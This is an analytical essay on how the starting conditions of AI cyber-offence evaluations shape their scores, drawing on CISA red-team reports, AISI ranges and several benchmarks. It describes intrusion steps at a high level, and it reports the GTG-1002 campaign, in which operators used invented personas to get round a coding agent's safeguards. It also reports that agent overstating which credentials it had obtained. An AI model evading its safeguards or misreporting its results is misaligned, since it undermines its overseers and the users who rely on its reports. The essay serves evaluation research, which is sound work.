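The share to give each starting point is hard to set, because reports on intrusions count how intruders got in more often than where they landed. An evaluator therefore has to guess most of the shares. The Last Ones avoids this problem by using a single starting point, which makes models easy to compare but leaves no way to tell how much of a model's score depends on that starting point.

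A real intruder also has to spend time getting a foothold, and may set off an alarm on the way. In AISI's ranges the agent starts undetected, however it is supposed to have got in, and it can't lose its access through anything it does afterwards. If a run fails, the evaluators can start another from the same place. At the July 2026 prices, a full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model, so a criminal could afford to repeat a failed attack many times. But a real victim might notice the first attempt and close the way in, and the attacker would then have to break in again.

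### A federal agency with two ways in

Professional red teams that start outside the network give some idea of what an assumed-breach start leaves out. CISA, the US agency that defends civilian government networks, tested a large federal organisation this way in 2023 (CISA, 2024). For about five months, its red team imitated a hostile state's hackers without warning the organisation's security staff.

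The team scanned the organisation's internet-facing systems and found a web server with a known, unpatched flaw. It used the flaw to enter a part of the network that ran Solaris, an operating system used mainly on servers. There it found a backup file with a weakly protected password, and it eventually controlled every machine in that part. It kept its access to sensitive databases and web applications for months, but it could not get into the Windows part of the network because it had no credentials there.

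While trying to cross, the team also worked from outside. It collected employees' names from public sources, worked out their email addresses from the organisation's usual pattern, and picked several people whose jobs involved regular contact with the public. One of them opened a malicious file, which gave the team access to an ordinary workstation.

The team got much further from this modest foothold than it had from the Solaris servers. Any user with a Windows account could look up information about the internal network, and the team downloaded hundreds of megabytes of it. It then found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on an open share. Two of the accounts in the file had extensive administrative rights, and nobody had changed their passwords in over eight years. The team took control of the entire Windows domain, the group of machines and accounts that the organisation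 managed together, and then reached a machine at another government body. The security staff never detected the team in those months.

The same people attacked from both footholds, which were in the same organisation. An evaluator who started them on the Solaris side and stopped the test before the phishing worked would have recorded that they could not reach the Windows domain. Starting them at the workstation would have given the opposite result.

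The network allowed movement from Solaris to Windows, but the team lacked a credential. Once it had Windows passwords, it went back and showed that it could make the move undetected. CISA thought a real adversary could probably have done this earlier by guessing passwords over a long period or using credentials from collections on the dark web. An agent in a closed range has no access to such collections, so on the Solaris side it would be worse off than the intruder it represents.

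A range's starting machine can also differ from a real one like this workstation. AISI's agents work from an attack machine that already holds their tools and has no antivirus program. CISA's team had to check which protective software was running before bringing its tools in. In this respect the range is easier. But the phished employee's computer gave the team an account on the Windows network, and therefore access to a directory of its users and machines. An agent that starts with a network connection but no account can't use that directory until it steals a login. The usual assumed breach may therefore give an agent too much help with tools and too little with accounts, and it's hard to say which error affects the score more.

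### An infrastructure company and a door left open

CISA's second account, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, describes a roughly three-month test that an American critical infrastructure organisation had requested. The red team knew nothing about the organisation's technology beforehand and again began with public sources, from which it learned about the network, security tools and staff.

This time phishing failed. The team sent tailored emails to 13 employees, and one of them ran two malicious files, but a security control the team had not known about blocked both. The team went back to searching the organisation's internet-facing systems and found a web shell, a small program that lets anyone who reaches it run commands on a web server. The organisation believed somebody had probably left it there after earlier security testing.

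The team used the web shell to get into the network. It found 61 private keys and a working Windows login in files that hundreds of users kept on a shared drive. Within a week the team had moved to several servers, and about two weeks after entry it controlled the machine that manages accounts for the Windows network.

These two tests broadly support Ghanem's first premise. The red teams tried four ways in and three worked, including one that an outsider had left behind. When one failed, the team looked for another. But two tests are weak evidence for a general rate. CISA also publishes such accounts because they contain lessons for defenders, so organisations that kept a red team out may be missing from them.

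The tests give less support to the idea that leaving out the break-in doesn't change what follows. CISA told the infrastructure company about the web shell as soon as the team had used it, since a real criminal might find it too. The warning prompted the defenders to search, and they detected much of the team's activity on the Linux servers. Over several weeks they cut off its access until it held only four machines. The team had to spend time rebuilding its position and reached many of its targets late or not at all.

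CISA's own warning caused much of that detection, so the case can't show how often a break-in gives an intruder away. It does show how losing surprise hurts an intruder. None of the models that completed The Last Ones had to defend a foothold against people trying to remove it, and a model that is good at exploring may be bad at defending a foothold.

The test then became more like an assumed breach. The team and its contacts in the organisation agreed that the defenders should stop blocking and only watch, so that the exercise could continue. The contacts also told the team which groups of machines to target next. Even a team that starts with no inside knowledge may therefore receive some later, when the client wants to see more than the first stage. CISA disclosed both changes, so readers can account for them.

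The targets included the internal network that held the industrial equipment. The team was able to alter data from that equipment but never found a path to the network. Cooling Tower has such a path because AISI arranges the weaknesses in its ranges into a chain. Its results measure whether a model can follow a path to industrial equipment where one exists, but a well-separated industrial network may not have one.

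### AISI's test of its own cloud

An assumed breach is most suitable when a real attacker would have the supplied access anyway. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes such a case. AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in the cloud platform its researchers work on. They attacked a staging version, a separate copy for testing changes, which held no real data but had the same defences as the live platform.

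The imagined attacker began with an ordinary researcher's command-line access to a developer's virtual machine. The task was to get past that account's limits and reach other researchers' data or credentials.

The test omits nothing for a dishonest researcher, because the institute gives researchers that access on their first day of work. An outsider could get it by stealing a researcher's account, or by hiding malicious code in a software package that a researcher installs, as the Shai-Hulud attackers did on thousands of machines. The test omits the outsider's break-in, but it still starts from a position that real attackers are known to reach.

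AISI tried three methods:

- A coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible weaknesses. This was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit, and sorting them took so much of the senior engineers' time that this became the most labour-intensive method.
- An autonomous agent worked inside the staging environment, starting from the researcher's access.
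- A security researcher directed a model step by step, approved each action, and followed up the best leads by hand.

The second and third methods both found a previously unknown error in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could combine five independent steps to get into other people's work and data without those people clicking on anything. One model found the attack using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the attack path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the error.

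Nobody had planted this chain, so in one respect it is stronger evidence than a completed run of The Last Ones. The weaknesses were ordinary mistakes by competent people, and the agent had no assurance that a way through existed. The evidence is weaker in another respect, because AISI presents the exercise as a case study and gives no success rate. The £150 covers one find by one model, not the staff time needed to set up the agent or check its claims. An outsider would also have to add the cost of getting the researcher's account.

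The exercise also provides some evidence about stealth, which AISI's ranges could not test. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected, among other things, repeated attempts to assume other credentials and unexpected traffic leaving the staging environment. A legitimate account may let an intruder in unnoticed, but it doesn't hide what the intruder does next. Whether the alerts would have stopped the attack depends on how quickly somebody read them. At the federal agency that CISA tested, protective software caught several of the red team's tools, including the original phishing file, but staff did not always check the alerts as part of their daily routine.

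Other organisations could copy AISI's approach, but they would have to choose the account based on their own staff's roles. At Larkmoor, an accounts clerk doesn't need the pump drawings for her work, so a test from her login would show whether the firm's internal barriers work. An engineer can probably open the drawings already, so a test from his account would measure very little.

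## Information about the target and its people

An intruder who wants Larkmoor's drawings would find an engineer's account more useful than the clerk's, but first has to learn who the engineers are. A name or job title helps the intruder decide whom to deceive, whose account to steal and which machine to search first, so good information about a target can save effort at every later step.

### Before and after entry

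An intruder can learn from outside which of Larkmoor's services face the internet, and often which version of the software each one runs. Many published flaws affect only certain versions, so a version number can show whether a flaw might apply. A supplier may advertise that it looks after Larkmoor's gateway, and if so it probably has a login.

Most of the network's layout is visible only from inside. An intruder there can also learn far more about the staff, as CISA's red team did from the federal agency's directory of users.

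| Information | From outside Larkmoor | From inside Larkmoor | Why an intruder wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services and software | Internet-facing systems, often with versions | Internal servers and applications | To see which known flaws might apply |
| Staff | Some names, roles and email addresses | A full directory, with each account's permissions | To choose whom to deceive or whose account to steal |
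| Suppliers | Names, from advertisements and press releases | Contracts, connections and supplier accounts | To find another way in |
| Network layout | Little beyond the public addresses | Subnets, and the machines that connect them | To find a route to the drawings |

An evaluator can let the agent discover each of these, supply it at the start, or leave it out of the range. Staff and suppliers are the easiest to leave out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover phishing, other social engineering or attacks through suppliers, so an agent tested on it has little use for an employee's job title.

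### Reconnaissance in a real campaign

Real intruders already use AI for some of this work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group behind it, GTG-1002, probably has links to China. According to MITRE, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The agent did reconnaissance, looked for flaws and exploited them, collected credentials and analysed data.

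Accounts differ on how much of the planning the human operators did. eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* reports that the operators set high-level goals and the AI split them into tasks such as scanning. MITRE reports that the operators split the attacks into tasks and used invented personas to get round the model's safeguards. Both may be right, since a person can divide a campaign into stages and leave the agent to divide each stage into commands.

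How much GTG-1002 told its agent affects what a realistic test should supply. If the agent received only a goal, it began much like the agent in Larkmoor's goal-only test. But if a person told it to scan a certain network and report back, that person had already done the planning, and an evaluator who leaves the planning to the agent is asking it to do more than GTG-1002 needed.

eSecurity Planet puts the AI's share at up to 90% of the intrusion activity. This is a share of the work, which can differ a lot from a share of the decisions. A person can choose a target in a minute and leave an agent with hours of scanning.

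The AI also overstated its findings, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. An operator would have had to check its reports before relying on them. A cyber range that scores only the final result doesn't measure how much of this checking the user has to do.

GTG-1002 is no longer an isolated case. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malware and the groups that use it, attaches 37 group labels to Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*. The labels alone don't show how many of those groups used a model for reconnaissance, or for intrusions at all.

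### Finding services and pages

Liu and colleagues' AgentCyberRange tests discovery in two separate stages. The web stage uses 15 real applications with 110 flaws, and the agent receives only the application's address. It has to find the pages, work out what input each one accepts, and show that a flaw has a real effect. Liu and colleagues planted 36 of the flaws behind ordinary features. In WordPress, a program for building websites, the agent has to get into the administration area and find the right function before it can test the planted flaw.

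In the network stage, the agent receives the addresses of one or more entry points. It has to break into an exposed service before it can reach anything deeper, so this stage includes initial access as well as lateral movement. But the agent doesn't have to find the organisation's systems on the internet, because the evaluators have already listed them. In the prompt, the evaluators also warn the agent that some entry points may be decoys and advise it to keep moving between machines. A real intruder would have to work out both without being told.

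The table gives the average success rate over three runs when the agents had the least information.

| Model | Web stage | Network stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

Comparing the columns can't show which stage is harder, because the tasks differ and agents had 150 steps for each web application but 500 for each network. Liu and colleagues also left out of Claude Opus 4.7's score 12 network runs in which it refused to continue.

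The web flaws that GPT-5.5 found varied a great deal between runs. It found about 18 in an average run but 31 different ones over three runs, 14 of them in only one run. The average therefore understates what an intruder could learn about a target by running the same search several times.

Agents were also poor at gathering information after they had broken in. One network contained a company wiki with credentials for the server that held the firm's source code. With those credentials, an agent could read the code, find a flaw in another application and exploit it to go further. None of the six systems completed this route. They broke into the wiki's server but didn't search the wiki systematically. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for security testing, failed at the same task.

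At Larkmoor, the equivalent would be getting into the office network but never opening the page that names the drawings server. The attempt would still have counted as a success in a test that ended at the break-in.

### A file of user names

Many company networks use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and machines. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) tested an agent on Game of Active Directory, a free practice network with five Windows servers and users named after characters from *Game of Thrones*. OpenAI's o1 model planned the attack, and its GPT-4o model wrote the commands. The agent started inside the network without an account.

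Happe and Cito gave the attack machine a file of possible user names to represent what an intruder might have collected from public sources. They modelled it on a published walkthrough of the same practice network. The walkthrough's author had made a similar list by searching an online film database.

The researchers printed the full prompt in their replication report, Happe and Cito's *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026). Besides the location of the user names, it included:

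- the range of network addresses to attack, and three machines to ignore
- a list of common passwords, which the agent could use for guessing offline but not for trying on live accounts
- the fact that the network and all its users dated from 2022, and that the current year was also 2022
- advice on using particular security tools.

The agent used the dates, which look like routine administrative details, to guess passwords made of a season and the year, a common choice among real employees. A real intruder would know the year but usually wouldn't know that every account was new.

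The agent took over at least one account in each of six two-hour runs, and five different accounts in all. Happe and Cito didn't run it without the file, so their results don't establish how much the names contributed. The names may have mattered little, because the agent could also get some information from the directory through guest access. The two OpenAI models date from 2024, and the file may matter even less for newer ones.

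If an evaluation supplies a list of user names, the model doesn't have to find the employees' names and work out how the company turns a name into a login, as an intruder normally would. Larkmoor's logins might consist of initials and a surname, or a staff number that no public source contains.

The list also contains very little information about the people on it. An agent can use it to try logins but can't deceive anyone, because the network's simulated users only generate background traffic. In their replication report, Happe and Cito mention an agent that prepared a targeted phishing campaign. The campaign got no results because the range had no outgoing mail server and nobody to answer, so its failure doesn't show whether the messages would have worked.

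Testing whether a model can profile people requires a different method. Heiding and colleagues measured the accuracy of automated profiles of real people in 2024, before the current generation of models. A range with invented employees can't repeat that measurement unless someone also invents public information about each employee. Even then, real people would be harder to profile, because they may share a name with someone else or have job titles listed online that are years out of date.

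### Eight thousand real machines

The largest search among these studies took place on a working university network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals and several AI agents to find weaknesses in about 8,000 machines across 12 subnets. The researchers neither added nor removed any machines. One of the agents was their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to other models that work in parallel.

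The professionals received a list of the university's address ranges, a connection to the five subnets that outsiders can't reach, and an account with a student's permissions. A dishonest insider would already have this kind of access, as with the researcher's account in AISI's test of its own cloud. The agents worked from the same kind of machine as the professionals, and most received the same instructions.

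The better of ARTEMIS's two versions came second overall, with nine valid findings from 11 reports. The professional who came first had done a lot of reconnaissance before the researchers provided a machine to work from. This sped up the professional's work, so the comparison doesn't show how the two would have ranked without the early reconnaissance.

All the professionals found something serious, and together they reported 49 distinct weaknesses. Most of them found the same two, but nearly every other weakness was found by only one or two participants. No expert working alone came close to covering the network in ten hours.

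Working in parallel gave ARTEMIS an advantage here. One professional noticed a directory server worth investigating, moved on to something else and never came back to it. When ARTEMIS found a similar lead, it immediately assigned another model to follow it. But ARTEMIS also reported findings too early and moved on, so it missed a more serious flaw in a system where it had already found a minor one.

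One participant found that the directory server revealed about 27,000 users without requiring a login, and that another service listed the department's students and staff with their home addresses. The participant rated the directory finding informational, but the final assessment rated it critical. Because the rules banned phishing and other social engineering, the study tests whether an agent finds personal information but not whether it can use it.

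ARTEMIS was less reliable than most of the professionals. Eight of the ten professionals made no invalid reports, while 18% of reports from the better version of ARTEMIS and 45% from the other were invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS mistook a web server's normal response for proof that a default password had worked, when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

Lin and colleagues then reran ARTEMIS on four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed, using five levels of hint. It found each of them at least once, which suggests that noticing the weaknesses had been a bigger obstacle than exploiting them. According to the results table, it succeeded in seven of 12 attempts with the three most specific levels of hint, and in one of eight with the two vaguest. The study's text gives a different result for one attempt, but the pattern holds either way. ARTEMIS had only one attempt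 per weakness at each level, so individual results are unreliable. For example, it found one weakness with a medium hint but missed it with a stronger one.

This study tested models from 2025, so its ranking of people and agents is probably out of date. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would otherwise have blocked. A network this large and disordered is still rare in this field and would be hard for an evaluator to reproduce.

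### Small ranges make searching cheap

Ranges contain far fewer irrelevant machines than real networks do. In Liu and colleagues' networks, more than one machine in four is on an attack path. At the university, the professionals found roughly one distinct weakness for every 160 machines. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because one weakness can affect several machines and the professionals surely missed some, but the gap is wide enough to change what a test measures.

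Suppose one machine in a network holds the credential an agent needs. The agent has 500 steps and uses ten to examine each machine properly, so it can examine 50. A quick scan first rules out some of the machines that lack the credential, without mistakenly excluding the right one. If the agent examines the remaining machines in random order, its chance of reaching the right one is 50 divided by the number remaining, up to 100%.

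| Useless machines that the scan rules out | Chance in a network of 20 | Chance in a network of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.6% |
| Half | 100% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 100% | 62% |
| 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

Success in the large network depends almost entirely on telling promising machines from useless ones, but in the small network of 20 machines, an agent without that ability does as well as an expert. A score from the small network therefore can't show how the agent would do in the large one, however carefully the evaluators built the machines.

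Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in ARTEMIS and in a simpler scaffold, CyAgent. The two scored about the same on capture-the-flag puzzles, at 48.6% and 45.9%, but on the university network ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and CyAgent 19.4. ARTEMIS divides a long search into sessions, keeps notes and tracks what it has yet to try, which helps little with a puzzle on one machine. Each scaffold had only one run on the university network, so some of the difference may be luck.

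A large network can be easier to attack than a small one, because an intruder who will accept any weakness has more to choose from among 8,000 machines than among 20. The extra machines make the search harder when the intruder wants one particular thing, such as Larkmoor's drawings.

The same applies to documents. Happe and Cito describe three files on the practice network's shared drives that might contain password information, and the agent noticed all three. It always recognised the password in one, failed to decrypt the password in another, and missed the significance of a word in the third, a message between two users. The network therefore tested the agent's ability to understand files much more than its ability to find them. By contrast, at the infrastructure company that CISA tested, the useful files were on a drive where hundreds of people kept their work.

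A language model may be well suited to searching a real drive, because it can read thousands of documents that would bore a person. The search would also use up the model's budget, and might fill its context window with irrelevant text such as minutes of old meetings. A range with three relevant files can't show whether the advantage outweighs these drawbacks.

### What a model already knows

A model can also skip reconnaissance if its training data contained the answer. Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) describes tests on nine simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One network reproduces the breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, in which attackers used a published flaw that the company hadn't fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the flaw at once and wrote code to exploit it without looking anything up. Using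 only standard tools, it copied out all the simulated personal data in two of five runs.

The original attackers also used a flaw that was already public, so a model's knowledge of it is not an unfair advantage. Such a model is a realistic threat to a company that is slow to install updates. The result is weaker evidence about flaws that became public after the model's training, which the model would have to look up or discover. The Equifax breach is also famous, so a model may have read how the attackers got in and what they did next, information that no real intruder would have before a break-in.

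Remembering a flaw is only part of an attack. Without a toolkit that turns general instructions into exact commands, Sonnet 4.5 made no progress on five of the nine networks. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that leading models scored about 70% on security questions, but only 20% to 40% in contests where they had to attack and defend systems at the same time.

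The Equifax results are already out of date. Claude Sonnet 3.5, released a little over a year before Sonnet 4.5, failed all five runs without the toolkit. Models released since then have gotten much further on other ranges, including AISI's The Last Ones, but those results don't show how much of the improvement comes from recalling more flaws and how much from searching better.

Game of Active Directory has a less obvious problem with what models remember from training. Happe and Cito's agent noticed that the users were characters from a television series and suggested passwords based on their stories. An intruder at a real firm would have to learn such things about each employee from social media or by talking to them, but the model knew them before the test began. This knowledge didn't always help, since the word the model overlooked in the message between two users is the name of a sword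 that one of them owns in the series.

Happe and Cito also checked whether the models had memorised the practice network itself. They searched the logs for actions that made sense only if the agent already knew the answer, such as using a password it hadn't discovered, and found none. This check might miss an agent that remembered which server to try first, because that choice would look like good judgement.

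Researchers would also need to repeat the check for every new model, because a model trained after 2025 may have read a description of an earlier agent's attack on the machines it is tested on. Happe and Cito published their logs, and their paper includes a password that the agent cracked. Other researchers still use the network, as in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026).

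Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by including 18 unpublished flaws along with the 36 they planted. They note that some of the published flaws have no public instructions for exploiting them. GPT-5.5 also found a flaw they hadn't known about in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, so the model can't have relied on memory alone.

An invented company can create the opposite error. A model has no information about Larkmoor's managers, suppliers or past troubles, because these exist only in the range. It may have a good deal of information about a large real company that newspapers have covered for decades, and an intruder using the model to attack that company would get this information without searching for it.

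## How the information given changes the score

Giving an agent information or access should raise its score, but how much depends on where the agent was failing. A list of staff helps little if the agent already finds possible ways in easily but can't use them. Simple arithmetic shows why, and helps interpret experiments that gave agents more or less information.

### Multiplying the stages

Suppose an attack on Larkmoor has three stages: reconnaissance, initial access, and everything from the foothold to the drawings. The chance of completing all three is

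P(success) = P(reconnaissance) × P(access given reconnaissance) × P(objective given access)

Reconnaissance succeeds here if the agent finds a possible way in. "Given" means that each later probability is calculated only from the attempts that reached that stage.

With invented values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the product is 0.144. This agent would succeed about 14% of the time in an end-to-end test and 60% of the time in an assumed-breach test, more than four times as often.

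With the same values, a briefing that covers all the reconnaissance raises the agent's success rate only to 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, because breaking in is still the weakest stage. If a newer agent broke in twice as often, with everything else unchanged, the end-to-end rate would double to about 29%, but the assumed-breach score would stay at 60%.

A low end-to-end success rate is easy to mistake for zero. If each run succeeds with probability 0.144, an evaluator who does ten runs has about a 21% chance of seeing no success (0.856¹⁰). But a criminal who tries the same agent on 20 independent targets has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.856²⁰).

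Real targets are not fully independent. Suppose the agent's 14.4% success rate is an average over two kinds of company. It succeeds 90% of the time against the 16% of companies that use one make of gateway, and never against the rest. A criminal who picks 20 companies at random still has a 96% chance of at least one success. But if one supplier installed the same gateway at all 20, the agent will get into either nearly all of them or none, and the chance of at least one success is only about 16%. Targets can also warn each other, so an early attack may make later ones harder.

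The ten laboratory runs have the same problem, since they all use one range with one make of gateway. In this example, the chance that all ten fail is about 84%, not 21%. Repeating a run many times in one range gives a good estimate for that range, but little information about companies with different weaknesses.

Multiplying results from separate tests can also mislead. The 60% from an assumed-breach test is the right third factor only if the supplied foothold resembles those the agent would have gained itself. An agent that has just broken in may have used most of its token budget, which lowers its chances of success. Its chances are higher if it learned useful things while breaking in, or if the companies it can break into tend to have poor internal security.

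### An early failure hides later ability

If an agent rarely gets past an early stage, the test provides almost no evidence about the later ones. This is why AISI drew no conclusion about industrial systems when the first version of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower.

Suppose two models each get through the office part in 5% of runs. If one then succeeds on the industrial part 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, they complete the range in 4.5% and 0.5% of runs. The chance of failing ten runs out of ten is about 63% for the first model and 95% for the second, so zero out of ten hardly distinguishes a model that is excellent at attacking industrial systems from one that is poor at it.

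Counting completed steps doesn't solve this, because the agent scores nothing for steps it never reached. AISI's puzzles don't solve it either. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks on average but did not complete Cooling Tower. That failure could have come from the office part, the industrial part or the need to connect them.

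Hidden ability can also make progress look sudden. Suppose a model succeeds on the industrial part half the time, and a new version improves only at the office part, from 5% to 60%. Its completion rate rises from 2.5% to 30%. Someone who sees zero completions in ten runs for the old version and three for the new one might conclude that the model has learned to attack industrial systems, when the old version could already do so. The later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten runs, but that result alone doesn't establish which skill had improved.

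Evaluators can measure a model's ability to complete the steps after an obstacle by running a second test that starts past it. For Cooling Tower, they could give the model a foothold next to the industrial network. The second test would not measure whether the model could reach that position, so they would need both results.

### Telling the agent which flaw to exploit

Several research groups have tested agents on the same software flaws with and without a description of each flaw. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the earliest of these experiments. It used 15 real flaws in open-source software, 14 of them from CVE, a public database of known vulnerabilities. The agent could browse websites, search the web and run commands.

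With the CVE description, the agent running on GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five attempts. Without it, the agent exploited one (7%). Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 15 flaws. The nine other models in the study, including GPT-3.5, exploited none of the flaws even with the description.

Fang and colleagues concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them, but finding them wasn't the only difficulty. Without descriptions, GPT-4 identified the correct vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. At the 87% success rate it achieved with descriptions, it would have exploited about four.

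Part of the explanation is that the 87% success rate allows five attempts at each flaw, while the agent may have identified a flaw in only one of its attempts. With the description, it succeeded in 40% of single attempts, so one would expect about two successes from five identified flaws, which is close to the one it achieved. The agent also didn't take more actions when it had to find the flaw itself, averaging 21.3 without the description and 24.3 with it. Fang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the model could process only a limited amount of text at once.

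In the one-day setting, evaluators tell the agent which known vulnerability the target has, and in the zero-day setting they don't. "Zero-day" usually means a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, but zero-day tests often use flaws that have been public for months. An agent might still recognise these from its training data or find them on the internet if it has access.

The one-day setting also removes part of the reconnaissance. Anyone can read the CVE database, but a one-day prompt identifies which of the many published flaws affects the target.

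### When the description makes little difference

Later results were less clear. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two settings on 40 critical flaws in web applications. It tested three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with up to five attempts per flaw. The descriptions were short and came from the US government's vulnerability database. One names a WordPress plug-in, the affected versions and the missing permission check that lets outsiders change data, but the agent still has to work out how to exploit it.

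The paper's results section gives the best success rates as 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, but its introduction gives 13% for the one-day setting. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on security agents, lists the original results as 10% and 12.5%, a difference of one flaw out of 40.

Errors in CVE-Bench may have affected scores more than the description did. *CyberEvolver* cites an audit estimating that fixing the benchmark's faults cut the best one-day result for one type of database attack from about 57.5% to about 12.5%. CVE-Bench is therefore weak evidence for any particular size of gap.

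One of its agents, AutoGPT, even did better over five attempts without the description than with it. Zhu and colleagues read AutoGPT's reasoning and found that in the zero-day setting it sometimes exploited an easier flaw than the one described. For example, a payroll program had a flaw in its login form that was easier to exploit than the listed one.

This could happen because CVE-Bench gives credit for any of eight kinds of damage, however the agent causes it, so a description can direct the agent's attention to a harder route. Real intruders can also take whatever route works, so the scoring is realistic in this respect. In AgentCyberRange's web stage, by contrast, the verifier checks whether the agent exploited the listed page, and exploiting another flaw earns no credit in the main score.

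*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the source code of programs with known memory errors and asked for an input that triggers the error. The benchmark has 1,507 such flaws from 188 projects. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at the lowest level of information, where the agent has the code but no description. With a short description, it reproduced 9.4% (141 flaws).

The 3.5% score underestimates the agent's ability to find flaws, because triggering any error other than the intended one counts as a failure. When Wang and colleagues let agents look for any flaw in the latest versions of 431 projects, an agent using GPT-5 found 22 that were previously unreported. An attacker willing to use any of those flaws would do better than the 3.5% score suggests.

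The description helped less with the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The agent reproduced five of them without it and eight with it. These numbers are too small to prove that the benefit differed for older flaws, but they are a reason to be careful with the overall comparison, because a description may help a model remember a flaw from its training data as well as find it.

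### Which details help

CyberGym has two further levels, one that adds a record of where the program crashed and another that adds the patch that fixed the flaw and the corrected code. Both raised GPT-4.1's success rate considerably. Giving the agent the patch is realistic, since attackers routinely study patches to learn how to attack systems that haven't been patched yet. Giving it the source code is realistic only if the target is open-source or the intruder has stolen the code.

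Liu and colleagues' AgentCyberRange tests separately how much it helps agents to know a flaw's location and its type. In its web stage, telling agents which pages contained flaws raised success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points. Adding the type of each flaw produced smaller and less consistent gains. This fits the paper's finding that agents often missed pages deep inside an application, since agents given the location don't have to find those pages themselves.

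In the network stage, a map helped several agents very little. They still had to work out which machines were vulnerable, set up a route to them and combine several steps. Naming specific weaknesses helped more. With the most detailed information, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3% in the network stage and from 16.1% to 33.0% in the web stage, but it still failed most tasks in both stages even after being told what was wrong with the targets.

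The network map helped these agents less than a few lines about specific flaws did, though an evaluator might expect a map to invalidate a test of reconnaissance. An agent that is better at planning might get more from the same map, so the value of a piece of starting information depends on the agent.

The information given can also change which agent looks best. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems. Each flaw had earned its finder a reward of between $10 and $30,485. The agents had up to three attempts per task and were tested at four levels of information: none, the general class of weakness, the class plus the title of the original report, and the full report.

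With no information, the agents succeeded on between 0% and 12.5% of tasks. With the full report, they succeeded on between 32.5% and 67.5%. The ranking also changed. OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model came first without information but fourth with the report. A simple agent using GPT-4.1 succeeded on no tasks without information but came third with the report, at 55%. A buyer who wanted an agent to find new flaws would therefore choose differently from one who wanted to check flaws already reported.

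The full-report condition also changes the task, which may account for some of the difference in scores. Without information, an agent can succeed by using any of the flaws recorded for that version of the system. With the report, it has to carry out one particular attack, but it also receives the program that checks for success.

Telling the eight agents only the class of weakness, such as "authorization bypass", nearly doubled the total value of the flaws they found, from $9,700 to $18,705. Zhang and colleagues point out that there are fewer than 1,000 such classes. An attacker without the hint could run the agent once for each class. This would be expensive, but because it is possible, an evaluator who supplies the class mainly saves the agent computing.

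### More attempts instead of more information

AgentCyberRange provides some evidence of how far repetition can replace information. GPT-5.5's success rates without hints rise considerably if a task counts as solved when any of three runs solves it:

| Stage | No hints, average run | No hints, any of three runs | Most detailed hints, average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 16.1% | 28.2% | 33.0% |
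| Network | 31.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

Three attempts without hints were almost as good as one attempt with the most detailed hints, so a single attempt without hints can make missing information look like a more serious obstacle than it is. The hints may still help, since an attacker who has them could also try three times.

Repeated attempts help more in this comparison than they would against a real network, because a real victim might notice the first attempt. An attacker can repeat attempts more safely by copying the target's software and practising on the copy, which is possible for a known open-source application but not for a company's internal network.

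### Giving the agent a plan

An evaluator can also break the attack into steps without naming a flaw. *Cybench* (2024), a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, has two modes. In the unguided mode, the agent receives only the puzzle. In the other, it also receives a series of smaller questions that lead towards the answer. In one puzzle, the agent must say which file contains the account credentials, then which file contains the flaw, then which operator in the code causes it, and so on until it finds the flag.

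*Cybench* scores runs with guiding questions in two ways. One score counts only whether the agent finds the flag after the questions. The other is the share of all the questions it answers, so an agent can get partial credit. Only the first is directly comparable with the score from an unguided run, because the goal in both is to find the flag. The questions still reveal a good deal, since asking which file contains the flaw tells the agent that the flaw is in one of the files.

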